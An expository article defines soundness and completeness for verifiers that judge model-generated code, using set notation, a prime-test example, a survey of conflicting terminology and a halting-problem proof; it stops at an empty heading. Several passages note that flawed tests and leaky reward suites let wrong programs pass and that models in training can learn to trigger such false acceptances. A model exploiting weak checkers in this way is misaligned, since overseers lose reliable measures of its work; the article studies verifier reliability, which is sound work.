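# Soundness and Completeness of Program Verifiers for Generated Code

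## Problems, acceptable programs and verifiers

A program verifier is a procedure that takes a programming problem and a program and decides whether the program solves the problem. Verifiers matter more now that language models write so much code. As Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026), models produce code faster than people can review it, so machines do more of the checking. How far anyone can rely on a verifier depends on its soundness and completeness. Roughly, a sound verifier never accepts a wrong program, and a complete verifier never rejects a right one. Both properties depend on what counts as a "right" program, which needs a careful definition.

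Suppose we ask a language model to write a function that takes an integer n and returns True if n is prime and False otherwise. How could someone check its answer?

The usual way to check a generated program is to run it. A programmer picks a few inputs and writes down the right answer for each (True for 3, False for 4), and a script compares the function's output with those answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark that works this way. It has 164 hand-written problems, each with a function signature, a short description and on average 7.7 tests.

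A more demanding way to check a function is to prove it correct. Someone states in a formal language what the function must do, and a tool checks a mathematical argument that it does so. The proof covers every permitted input, not just the finitely many that tests can cover.

A model can also act as the verifier. In the experiments of *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the prompt contains the problem description and the expected function signature, and the model judges whether a candidate implementation is correct. The researchers then compare its answer with the result of running tests. The paper notes that if a wrong function passes the tests and the model rightly calls it wrong, this comparison counts the model's answer as an error. Tests are a checker too, so when they disagree with the model, we need a standard independent of both to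 determine which is mistaken.

### Two sets of programs

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) provides such a standard in an appendix. The paper is about training a model on formally verified code, but its notation fits any kind of checker.

Write $x$ for a problem and $y$ for a program, and let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of all possible programs. Each problem has an acceptable set $Y_x$, which contains every program that correctly solves $x$. A verifier $v$ takes a problem and a program and returns $v(x,y) = 1$ to accept or $v(x,y) = 0$ to reject. The programs that it accepts for problem $x$ form the accepted set:

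$$Z_x = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid v(x,y) = 1 \,\}$$

For the prime task, $Y_x$ is infinite, since renaming a variable in an acceptable program gives another acceptable program. *Proofs and Programming II*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, contains two quite different members, at least if the task concerns positive integers of ordinary size. One program goes through all the numbers from 1 to n and checks that only 1 and n divide n. The other looks for divisors between 2 and the square root of n, which is much faster.

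Now suppose the verifier is a test suite with a single test, which checks that the function returns True for 3. Wilf and colleagues point out that the program `return n == 3` passes, so it is in $Z_x$ but not in $Y_x$. Adding a test for 4 does not exclude it, because the program correctly returns False for 4. It fails a test for 5, but `return n in (3, 5)` passes all three tests.

These changes to the verifier alter $Z_x$ but not $Y_x$, because the problem alone determines which programs are acceptable. A false acceptance is a program in $Z_x$ but outside $Y_x$, and a false rejection is a program in $Y_x$ but outside $Z_x$. False rejections are just as easy to produce. For example, if the task doesn't name the function, the model calls it `check_prime`, and the test script looks for `is_prime`, an acceptable program fails.

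### Specifications, and two kinds of correctness

The clearest way to pin down $Y_x$ is to write a specification, a precise statement of which inputs the program must handle and what it must return for them. The condition on inputs is the precondition and the condition on results is the postcondition. For the prime task, the postcondition is that the result is True exactly when

$$n > 1 \;\land\; \forall d \in \mathbb{N}\; (d \mid n \Rightarrow d = 1 \lor d = n)$$

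In words, n is greater than 1, and no natural number divides it except 1 and n itself. Wolff and Tuong, in *Theory IsPrime*, attach this kind of postcondition to a prime test in the proof assistant Isabelle, together with the precondition that n is at most 65,536. (Their file leaves the correctness proof unfinished. Stating a specification and proving a program against it are separate jobs.)

Functions need preconditions mostly because machine numbers have a limited range. Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a page from the guide to a verifier for the Rust language, shows this with a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by 8. The result must lie between −128 and 127, so Verus reports a possible overflow until the programmer adds the precondition that the input is at least −16 and less than 16. Verus then accepts the function and reports an error in any caller that passes it 20.

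A precondition is part of the problem, so changing it changes $Y_x$. A prime test on unsigned 32-bit integers might try the divisors i = 2, 3, 4 and so on for as long as i × i ≤ n. This test is always right for n up to 65,536, but it fails on 4,294,967,291, a prime just below 2³². When i reaches 65,536, its square is exactly 2³², which wraps around to 0, so the loop continues. Eventually i equals n, and the program returns False because n divides n. The same program is acceptable under Wolff and Tuong's precondition and unacceptable if n may be any 32-bit number. *Theory IsPrime_Ex* in the Archive of Formal Proofs contains finished proofs of two prime tests written in C that cover the whole 32-bit range, and the proof for the faster one has to show that i never exceeds 65,536.

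The Toronto notes have a similar problem with negative numbers. They prove that n is prime if and only if n > 1 and nothing from 2 to √n divides it, and they conclude that the faster program is correct for every integer. The theorem is correct, but the program takes the square root before it compares n with 1, so in Python it raises an error on −7 instead of returning False. A precondition that excludes negative numbers would fix this.

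On −7 the program gives no answer, which computer scientists distinguish from giving a wrong one. A program is partially correct if every result it returns satisfies the postcondition. It is totally correct if it also always returns a result for a permitted input. For example, a prime test by trial division whose author forgot the line that increases i correctly returns True for 3 and False for 4, but runs forever on 5. That program is partially correct. Even a program that consists only of an endless loop is partially correct, whatever the specification.

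Proving total correctness therefore takes an extra step. In the Archive of Formal Proofs example, each loop has a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot fall below zero (n − i for the simpler function), so the loop must end. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* says that its default check is weaker, showing only that a function terminates provided that everything it calls terminates too. The guide advises users to treat this check only as a lint, meaning a useful warning. Judging whether a verifier was right to accept a program therefore requires first deciding whether $Y_x$ includes programs that never finish.

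### Tasks in words

With a formal specification, $Y_x$ is the set of programs that satisfy it. Most requests to a language model are in ordinary language, though, which makes the acceptable set harder to determine. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) models such a task as a relation that pairs each input with every output that is valid for it. This is a reasonable idealization, but nobody has written the relation down, and it may be impossible to do so.

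Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], dropping both. Only the user can settle which is right, and the user may not have thought about it. Requests about real software leave more unspecified, such as how fast the program must run or what else in the code it may change. We can often tell whether a particular program is acceptable (`return n == 3` is unacceptable on any reading) without being able to state exactly which programs are. Even a formal specification doesn't remove the difficulty, since it may not match what the user wanted.

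### The uses of a verdict

People or their software usually act on a verifier's verdict, and the harm caused by a mistaken verdict depends on the action.

The most familiar use is a benchmark score, which is just the share of problems on which the verifier accepted a model's program. In the score itself the two mistakes weigh the same: a false acceptance adds one problem and a false rejection takes one away. The damage comes from what people conclude. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, with tests that decide whether a model's change resolves each issue. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of these problems and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue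 never mentions, so many valid fixes fail before the tests even start. A reader of the score would put those failures down to the model. (OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, so the figure does not describe the whole benchmark.)

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the suggested replacement, are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI uses results like these in decisions about safety and deployment, where a false rejection could hide an ability that the developer needs to know about, and a false acceptance credits the model with an ability it lacks.

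When a verifier chooses among samples, false acceptances usually matter more than false rejections. In the simplest version, a model keeps writing programs until the verifier accepts one, and the user gets that program. After a false rejection, the model tries again, which usually takes little compute, unless the verifier rejects every correct program the model can write. A false acceptance ends the search and gives the user a faulty program. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) assign a correct program a value of 1 and a faulty one a value between 0 and −8. If a faulty program has a value of −4, returning an accepted program is worthwhile on average only when more than four in five accepted programs are correct. With values like these, they found that the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and could be zero for a weak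 model, even when computing was free.

False rejections matter more when good candidates are scarce, and reducing false acceptances can increase false rejections. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge solutions to programming contests. If such a judge accepts an incorrect program, a repair process can stop before the bug is fixed, so they tried an extra penalty for false acceptances. On the harder problems in their benchmark, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the judge accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final model.

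In training, the verdict becomes a reward. The model writes several programs for each problem, and training makes the ones that earned a 1 more likely. A false acceptance therefore makes the model more likely to write the faulty program again. These errors also tend to recur. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes that a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out as random noise would. Similarly, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found across 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall its progress or make it collapse.

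The effect of a false rejection depends on the training method. Some methods lower the probability of every rejected program, including correct ones that the verifier rejected by mistake. Wilf and colleagues knew that their verifier would reject some correct programs, so they trained only on accepted ones. With this method, a false rejection only leaves a correct program out of the training data.

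Finally, a verdict can decide whether a change gets merged into a software project. A false acceptance introduces a bug, or at least code that is hard to maintain. A false rejection wastes the work and the reviewer's time. In many projects, maintainers make this decision, and they look at more than tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some of those changes did not fix the issue or broke other code, which makes them false acceptances by any definition. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

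The tests were correct to pass that last group if the problem is to resolve the issue, since those changes are then in $Y_x$, but incorrect if the problem is to write a change that the project will accept. Using the maintainers' own decisions as a substitute for $Y_x$ also requires some caution, because when METR showed them human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, they accepted only 68%.

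## The two definitions and what follows from them

A sound verifier never accepts an incorrect program, and a complete verifier never rejects a correct one. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* describes banks that make both kinds of error. They let fraudulent card payments through, which is a false acceptance, and then refuse a genuine card because its owner is somewhere exotic, which is a false rejection.

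Wilf and colleagues define both properties for a single problem first. A verifier is sound for problem $x$ if every program that it accepts is acceptable:

$$Z_x \subseteq Y_x$$

It is complete for problem $x$ if it accepts every acceptable program:

$$Y_x \subseteq Z_x$$

Now let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all problems that the verifier might receive. A verifier is sound, without further qualification, if it is sound for every problem in $\mathcal{X}$, and complete if it is complete for every problem in $\mathcal{X}$. Written out in full:

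$$\text{sound:}\quad \forall x \in \mathcal{X}\;\; \forall y \in \mathcal{Y}\;\; \big(v(x,y) = 1 \Rightarrow y \in Y_x\big)$$

$$\text{complete:}\quad \forall x \in \mathcal{X}\;\; \forall y \in \mathcal{Y}\;\; \big(y \in Y_x \Rightarrow v(x,y) = 1\big)$$

Both definitions cover all programs on all problems, so one exception is enough to violate either. Accepting a single bad program makes a verifier unsound, and rejecting a single good one makes it incomplete, even if it judges every other program correctly. The definitions don't account for how often mistakes happen. A verifier that wrongly accepts one program in a billion is as unsound as one that wrongly accepts half, so distinguishing them requires an error rate.

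Because soundness allows no exceptions, one false acceptance refutes it, as `return n == 3` did for the test suite that only tried 3. But we can't establish soundness by example. Even if a verifier runs on a million programs without a false acceptance, it could wrongly accept the next one, because the set of possible programs is infinite. Establishing soundness takes an argument about how the verifier works.

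The definitions also determine what we can conclude from a verdict. If a sound verifier accepts a program, the program is correct. If it rejects the program, the program may be wrong, or the verifier may have failed to recognize that it is correct. A complete verifier rejects only wrong programs, but its acceptance doesn't prove that a program is correct. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato reflect this in their notation in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. Their verifier answers either "true" or "?", which means "don't know". They observe that "?" amounts to "no" only when the verifier is complete as well as sound.

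Two verifiers that are both sound and complete must give identical answers, because each accepts exactly the acceptable programs. Sound but incomplete verifiers can accept very different sets of programs.

### Five programs and four verifiers

A small example shows that the properties can occur in any combination. The task is again to write a function that says whether n is prime, but the precondition now limits n to whole numbers from 1 to 100. Suppose that only five programs exist:

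- `slow` checks that n > 1 and tries every divisor from 2 to n − 1.
- `fast` checks that n > 1 and tries every divisor from 2 to √n.
- `lookup` checks whether n is in a list of the 25 primes below 100.
- `only3` is the program `return n == 3`.
- `buggy` is `fast` without the check that n > 1, so it returns True for 1 and is right about every other number.

The acceptable set is {`slow`, `fast`, `lookup`}. Four verifiers judge the programs. The exhaustive run tries all 100 inputs and compares the results with a correct list of answers. The exact match accepts a program only if its text is identical to the stored solution, `slow`. The short suite tests 3, 4 and 5. The mistaken suite runs the same three tests and a fourth that expects True for 1, because its author thinks 1 is prime.

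| Verifier | `slow` | `fast` | `lookup` | `only3` | `buggy` | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive run | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject | yes | yes |
| Exact match | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject | yes | no |
| Short suite | accept | accept | accept | reject | accept | no | yes |
| Mistaken suite | reject | reject | reject | reject | accept | no | no |

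The mistaken suite misclassifies four of the five programs because of one wrong expected answer. It rejects all three correct programs and accepts the one program that makes the same mistake as the suite's author.

With five programs, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible accepted sets. A sound verifier accepts only programs from the three acceptable ones, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible sets. A complete verifier must accept all three but may accept or reject each of the two bad programs, which leaves 2² = 4. Only the set of exactly the three acceptable programs is both sound and complete, and 21 of the 32 sets are neither.

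### Verifiers that ignore the program

The eight sound possibilities include the empty set, where the verifier rejects every program. A verifier that does this is sound for every problem and in every programming language, because it never accepts a wrong program. The four complete possibilities include the set of all five programs. A verifier that accepts everything is complete because it never rejects a right program.

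Both verifiers are useless because neither looks at the program, and researchers on proofs and on testing have each had to deal with one of them. Cousot and colleagues note that always answering "?" is "vacuously sound", so they define a separate property, nontriviality, which a verifier has if it can prove at least something about each program. In testing, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl found in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011) that an earlier theory by Gourlay required correct programs to pass every test but imposed no condition on incorrect ones, so a checker that passes everything satisfies it.

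Soundness alone is not enough to recommend a verifier, because a sound verifier can still reject correct programs. A buyer should also ask which correct programs it accepts. Wilf and colleagues, for example, train a model only on programs that the verifier accepts. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but would leave the model no training data, while one that accepted everything would have the model train on all its own mistakes.

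Between these extremes, an incomplete verifier can still be useful. *Of compiler warnings discussions* (2013), a post on the blog of the C analyzer Frama-C, mentions an unfinished analysis of the compression library zlib that had produced plenty of false alarms and one real issue, which was extremely minor. Whether such a result is worth the effort depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how long it takes someone to go through the alarms.

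### Combining verifiers

People often combine verifiers. A project might require that a change pass its tests and also satisfy a reviewer, or a developer might accept a proof from either of two tools. The definitions determine whether the combination keeps the soundness or completeness of the individual verifiers.

Suppose a program must get past both $v_1$ and $v_2$, with accepted sets $Z^1_x$ and $Z^2_x$. The combination accepts the intersection $Z^1_x \cap Z^2_x$. If $v_1$ is sound, then

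$$Z^1_x \cap Z^2_x \subseteq Z^1_x \subseteq Y_x,$$

so the combination is sound, however bad $v_2$ may be. Completeness is more demanding. The intersection contains all of $Y_x$ only if each of the two sets does, so the combination is complete only if both verifiers are.

If approval from either verifier is enough, the combination accepts the union $Z^1_x \cup Z^2_x$. The union contains $Y_x$ whenever one of the two sets does, so one complete verifier makes the combination complete. But the combination also accepts any incorrect program that either verifier accepts, so it is sound only if both verifiers are.

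| Rule | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | if at least one is sound | only if both are complete |
| Either may accept | only if both are sound | if at least one is complete |

Each test in a suite is a small verifier, and the suite accepts a program only if every test accepts it. One wrong expected answer therefore made the mistaken suite incomplete, because adding correct tests cannot make the suite accept a program that the wrong test rejects.

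The condition in the table is "if at least one is sound", not "only if", because two unsound verifiers can make a sound pair if no wrong program passes both. Take the short suite, whose only false acceptance is `buggy`, and a separate verifier whose only test expects False for 1. That test rejects `buggy` but accepts `only3`. The only programs both verifiers accept are `slow`, `fast` and `lookup`, so the pair is sound and complete for these five programs. Two incomplete verifiers can likewise make a complete pair under the either-may-accept rule, if every right program is accepted by at least one of them.

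The same reasoning covers votes. Suppose there are $m$ verifiers and a program needs at least $k$ acceptances. If at most $k - 1$ of the verifiers are unsound, then at least one of the $k$ acceptances comes from a sound verifier, so the program is right. And if at most $m - k$ are incomplete, then at least $k$ complete verifiers remain to accept every right program. A two-out-of-three vote therefore tolerates one unsound member and one incomplete member. In general the two tolerances, $k - 1$ and $m - k$, add up to $m - 1$ whatever the threshold. Raising $k$ protects soundness against one more bad verifier and costs exactly one verifier's worth of protection for completeness. (These are guarantees for the worst case. A panel whose members make different mistakes can do better, as the pair of test suites did.)

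Someone who has one sound verifier and one complete verifier may do best to keep their results separate, because either way of merging them loses information. If the sound verifier accepts a program, the program is right, and if the complete verifier rejects it, it is wrong. If the sound one rejects it and the complete one accepts it, the question remains open. With the exact match and the short suite, `slow` is certainly right, `only3` is certainly wrong, and someone still has to examine `fast`, `lookup` and `buggy`.

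### Which problems and which programs

Every claim of soundness or completeness is relative to a set of problems $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of programs $\mathcal{Y}$. Because both definitions quantify over all members of these sets, a verifier keeps either property when a set shrinks but may lose it when a set grows.

The pair of test suites was sound and complete for five programs, but adding a sixth, `return n in (3, 5)`, makes it unsound even though the tests are unchanged. The new program gives the expected answers for 1, 3, 4 and 5, so both suites accept it, but it is wrong about 2.

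Adding a problem can have the same effect. Suppose the verifier must also judge programs for a version of the task in which n can be any positive integer. On this problem `lookup` is wrong, because 101 is prime and not in its list. The exhaustive run still tries only the numbers up to 100 and accepts `lookup`, so it is unsound for the new problem, though still sound for the old one. The exhaustive run also never returns a verdict if a program runs forever on some input, and a verifier must always return one. A time limit would fix that, but the verifier would then reject correct programs that are too slow, unless the problem itself includes the limit.

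The same issue arises with professional tools for static analysis, which examine a program's code without running it. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that people expect such an analysis to be sound, meaning that its result covers every possible execution. To keep the computation manageable, the result also includes some behavior that never occurs. A verifier that accepts a program only when nothing in the result violates the specification is also sound in Wilf and colleagues' sense. It is usually incomplete, because it may reject a correct program over behavior that never occurs.

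In practice, a soundness claim rarely covers the whole programming language. Analyses that are sound for a restricted model of a language are typically unsound for the full language, according to a 2016 talk abstract from the programming conference SPLASH. Smaragdakis, a researcher at the University of Athens, blames highly dynamic features such as `eval`, which runs text as code, and loading new code while the program runs. *In Defense of Soundiness* uses the word "soundy" for the usual compromise, in which a tool treats most of the language soundly but deliberately leaves gaps that experts know about. It reports that, outside a small group of experts, the research community is largely unaware of how common these gaps are.

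A stricter way to handle a difficult feature, such as `eval`, is to reject every program that uses it. Formally, this combines two verifiers that must both accept. One checks that the program stays within the restricted language, and the other is sound for programs that do. Neither is sound alone, but the combination is, although it rejects every correct program that uses `eval`. Rejecting a feature rather than ignoring it matters for code from a language model, because nothing restricts the model to the part of the language that the tool supports.

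### The same words in logic

Other writers apply "sound" and "complete" to different things, and sometimes swap their meanings. Xin (2009), in *on definition of soundness and completeness*, a post to a compilers newsgroup, complained that research papers often defined the two terms differently from what a reader would expect.

The terms come from mathematical logic. Xie, Naik and colleagues explain in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* that a system of deduction is sound if it proves only valid arguments and complete if it proves all valid arguments. The definitions for verifiers replace "the system proves the statement" with "the verifier accepts y for problem x", and "the statement is valid" with "y is acceptable".

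A complete proof system doesn't automatically provide a complete verifier. A proof system is complete if every valid statement has a proof, even if nobody knows how to find it or when to stop looking, whereas a verifier has to return yes or no every time. First-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", has a sound and complete proof system, but no procedure can decide for every formula whether it is valid.

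Logicians also use "complete" in a second sense. A theory, meaning a set of axioms and their consequences, is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Gödel's incompleteness theorems use this sense, which also appears in work on specifications.

### Bug finders

A bug finder reads a program and reports errors. Xie and colleagues call such a tool sound if it can detect all possible errors of a certain class. At the same 2005 workshop, Patrice Godefroid used the word for nearly the opposite. Reid (2020), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, summarizes Godefroid's argument that researchers should concentrate on "sound bugs", which can really occur, and avoid "unsound bugs", which are false alarms. In *Soundness and its role in bug detection systems*, Reid recommends reading the two papers together because they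 interpret soundness in completely different ways.

Both definitions are still in use. Lecture slides from a 2026 security course at POSTECH define a sound algorithm as one that reports only real bugs. In the SPLASH abstract, the meaning depends on the technique. A sound static analysis catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which runs the program, reports only real ones. *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, uses "sound" for tools that miss no bugs and warns that others use it for tools without false alarms. The University of Washington lecture slides *Static Analysis in Industry* define a sound analysis as one with neither missed bugs nor false alarms, which they then call impossible.

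The disagreement is about which statement the tool is trying to prove. A verifier tries to prove "this program is right" and a bug finder tries to prove "this program is wrong". Any bug finder becomes a verifier if we treat silence as acceptance. Suppose the bug finder never raises a false alarm, so that whenever it reports something, the program really is wrong. Then it is silent about every right program, which means that the verifier accepts every right program and is complete. In symbols, with a bar for "all programs outside this set":

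$$\overline{Z_x} \subseteq \overline{Y_x} \iff Y_x \subseteq Z_x$$

*A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover* (Arcane Sentiment, 2014) quotes the developers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder for C and C++, who described their product as unsound because it did not verify the absence of errors. It could skip difficult functions or even entire files to keep false alarms down. Reporting no errors in a file counts as accepting it, even if the file was skipped, so Coverity is indeed unsound as a verifier.

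Two complications prevent a simple exchange of labels. First, bug finders report individual errors, whereas a verifier accepts or rejects the whole program. If a tool reports one real bug and one imaginary one in the same program, the second report is a false alarm, but rejecting the program is still correct. A tool can therefore raise false alarms and still be complete as a verifier. Second, the phrase "of a certain class" limits what soundness covers. A tool that catches every possible division by zero is sound if $Y_x$ is the set of programs that never divide by zero, but it will accept `return n == 3` as a prime test.

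The term "false positive" is also ambiguous. In the Washington slides, it means a report of something that isn't a flaw. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby, writing about ESC/Java2, a Java checker that is neither sound nor complete, use it to mean an error that the tool misses. They apparently count a program that passes as a positive result. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the ambiguity because they name the verdict.

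### Tests and their oracles

Testing researchers apply "sound" and "complete" to an oracle, which decides whether the result of a test run is correct. Staats and colleagues call an oracle sound for a given program and test if it passes the run only when the program behaved correctly on that test. It is complete if it passes the run whenever the program behaved correctly, and perfect if it is both. An oracle that accepts only 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 is incomplete if the application doesn't need more accuracy than that. An oracle that checks only some of the outputs is unsound because it can miss an error in the others. Staats and colleagues consider this normal, and say that most oracles are designed only to be complete.

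These inclusions go in the same direction as Wilf and colleagues', but they concern a single run rather than the whole program. In the toy example, the short suite's oracle is perfect because its expected answers for 3, 4 and 5 are all correct. The suite is still unsound as a verifier, because `buggy` fails on an input that the suite doesn't include.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares an oracle with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. It also defines soundness and completeness for oracles that may answer differently each time, as a language model can. Such an oracle is probabilistically sound if it accepts with probability above ½ + ε only when the behavior is correct, and probabilistically complete if it accepts all correct behavior with probability above ½ + ε, where ε is a margin that isn't negligibly small.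 The margin is meant to let repeated sampling make the answer as certain as we like. But the definition of soundness is slightly too weak for a simple majority vote, because it lets an oracle accept incorrect behavior with a probability between ½ and ½ + ε, and over enough repetitions the majority would then accept it too. To prevent this, the probability of accepting incorrect behavior has to stay below ½.

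Work on generating tests with language models reverses the two terms. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a test sound if a reference solution passes it, and discriminative if incorrect programs fail it. If we treat the test as a verifier, their soundness rules out one false rejection, that of the reference solution, so it is part of completeness. When each input has only one correct output, their soundness is equivalent to completeness, because every correct program gives the same output as the reference. But if the task is to return any prime greater than n, the reference might return 11 for n = 10. A test that requires 11 would then be sound by their definition, yet it would reject a correct program that returns 13.

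Rewarding a model only for tests that the reference solution passes recreates the problem of the verifier that accepts everything, because the model gains nothing from writing difficult tests and drifts toward trivial ones. After a first stage with this reward, Xu and colleagues therefore switch to a stricter one, which the model receives only if the reference passes the test and a particular incorrect program fails it.

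### Specifications

When a language model writes both the program and its specification, the specification can be too loose or too strict. Two recent projects measure this as "soundness" and "completeness", but they define the terms in nearly opposite ways.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in the proof assistant Lean, compares a generated specification with a correct one. The generated specification is sound if every program that satisfies it also satisfies the correct one, and complete if the reverse holds. These are Wilf and colleagues' inclusions, where $Z_x$ is now the set of programs that satisfy the generated specification.

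VERINA then splits the two properties between preconditions and postconditions. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the correct precondition and postcondition, and $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{Q}$ for the generated ones, with $i$ for an input and $o$ for an output:

$$\hat{P} \text{ is sound:}\quad \forall i\; \big(P(i) \Rightarrow \hat{P}(i)\big)$$

$$\hat{Q} \text{ is sound:}\quad \forall i, o\; \big(P(i) \land \hat{Q}(i,o) \Rightarrow Q(i,o)\big)$$

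For completeness, $P$ and $\hat{P}$ swap places in the first line, and $Q$ and $\hat{Q}$ in the second. The precondition and postcondition implications run in opposite directions because a precondition limits which inputs the program must handle. One VERINA task is to remove the element at position k from an array, where positions start at 0 and k must be less than the array's size. If the generated precondition requires k to be less than the size minus 1, it excludes the last position. A program that crashes there would satisfy the specification, so the precondition is unsound. If it instead allows any k less than the size plus 1, it includes a position beyond the end, which a correct program need not handle, so the precondition is incomplete.

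*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for generating programs with proofs in the language Dafny. The paper calls a specification sound on a test case if it permits the known correct output, and complete if it permits no other output for that input.

Their paper introduces Dafny with a method that returns the larger of two integers, a and b. The postcondition says that the result m is at least a and at least b, and that m equals a or b. If a model leaves out the requirement that m equals a or b, the weakened postcondition permits both the correct answer, 3, and an incorrect one, such as 7, for a = 2 and b = 3. This postcondition is sound but incomplete by ATLAS's definitions, and complete but unsound by VERINA's, since it admits every correct program and some incorrect ones.

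Both definitions have a basis in logic. Ye and colleagues treat a specification as a filter on programs and ask whether every program that passes is correct. Bakšys and colleagues treat it as something closer to a theory of the task, which should be true of the known examples and strong enough to determine the output, much as a complete theory proves or refutes every statement in its language. The correspondence isn't exact, because ATLAS checks individual test cases and assumes that each has one correct output. If the task is to return any prime greater than n, a perfect specification permits both 11 and 13 when n is 10, so it would be complete by VERINA's definition and incomplete by ATLAS's.

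A check on a list of answers is also called complete if it guarantees that no answer is missing. Yin (2026) points out in *Grading the Graders* that substituting a proposed solution into an equation can confirm that solution but can't show that there are no others. No property of a program verifier corresponds directly to this kind of completeness.

The table translates each usage into Wilf and colleagues' terms, treating silence from a bug finder as acceptance.

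| Where the words appear | "Sound" there | As a verifier | "Complete" there | As a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof systems in logic | proves only valid statements | sound | proves every valid statement | complete, if the search for a proof always ends |
| Bug finders that miss nothing (Xie and colleagues, Electronic Design) | reports every bug of a class | sound for that class | reports only real bugs | complete for that class |
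| Bug finders without false alarms (Godefroid, POSTECH) | reports only real bugs | complete | reports every bug | sound |
| University of Washington slides | no missed bugs and no false alarms | sound and complete | not used | none |
| Test oracles (Staats and colleagues, Barr and colleagues) | passes only correct behavior | sound for the runs tried | passes all correct behavior | complete for the runs tried |
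| Generated tests (Xu and colleagues) | the reference solution passes | complete, if each input has one correct output | "discriminative": incorrect programs fail | sound, for the incorrect programs considered |
| Specifications in VERINA (Ye and colleagues) | admits only correct programs | sound | admits every correct program | complete |
| Specifications in ATLAS (Bakšys and colleagues) | permits the known correct output | complete for that test case | permits no other output | sound for that test case |
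| Lists of answers (Yin) | not used | none | no answer is missing | none |

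## Why no general verifier is both sound and complete

The exhaustive run in the prime example was both sound and complete only because there were 100 inputs and all five programs finished on each of them. For programs in an ordinary programming language, no verifier can be both. Wilf and colleagues, who trace this limit to a theorem from 1953, use it to explain why their own verifier rejects some correct programs.

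### The theorem

The theorem concerns Turing-complete languages, such as Python and Rust, which can express any computation that a computer could carry out with unlimited time and memory. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) considered programs that list the members of a set of numbers. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can tell from a program whether its set has the property. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions.

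The version for verifiers has four premises. Take a problem $x$ and suppose that:

1. The verifier is an algorithm that returns a verdict on every program after a finite time.
2. The programs are written in a Turing-complete language.
3. Whether a program is acceptable depends only on its input-output behavior. If two programs return the same results on the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs, then either both are in $Y_x$ or neither is.
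4. Some programs are in $Y_x$ and some are not.

Then the verifier is unsound for $x$, incomplete for $x$, or both.

The impossibility holds for each problem separately, so restricting a verifier to one problem doesn't avoid it. For example, a verifier built only to recognize correct primality tests will still misjudge some program.

### The proof

The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every program and input. If one could, someone could use it to write a program `d` that takes the text of a program `p`, checks whether `p` halts when given its own text, and then runs forever if `p` halts and stops if `p` doesn't. Given its own text, `d` would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction.

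A verifier that was both sound and complete for $x$ would solve the halting problem. To see this, take any machine M, any input w and a program `g`, and build a new program:

```
def t(n):
    run M on w and ignore the result
    return g(n)
```

We can write `t` without knowing whether M halts on w. If M halts, `t` behaves like `g` after a delay. If M doesn't halt, `t` runs its first line forever on every input. A verifier that can distinguish these two behaviors can therefore decide whether M halts on w. We need to choose `g` so that exactly one of the behaviors is acceptable, and the choice depends on whether $Y_x$ includes programs that never finish.

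Under total correctness, an endless loop is unacceptable if the precondition permits at least one input. We therefore choose a correct `g`, such as `slow`, which tries every divisor. Then `t` is acceptable if and only if M halts on w.

Under partial correctness, an endless loop is acceptable, so we choose a wrong `g`, such as `return n == 3`. Then `t` is acceptable if and only if M never halts on w.

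In either case, a sound and complete verifier's verdict on `t` would show whether M halts on w. Since the verifier always returns a verdict, and M and w were arbitrary, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of permitted inputs. The theorem still applies if n is limited to whole numbers from 1 to 100, or even to a single number, as long as there is no limit on how long the programs may run.

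### A program that the verifier misjudges

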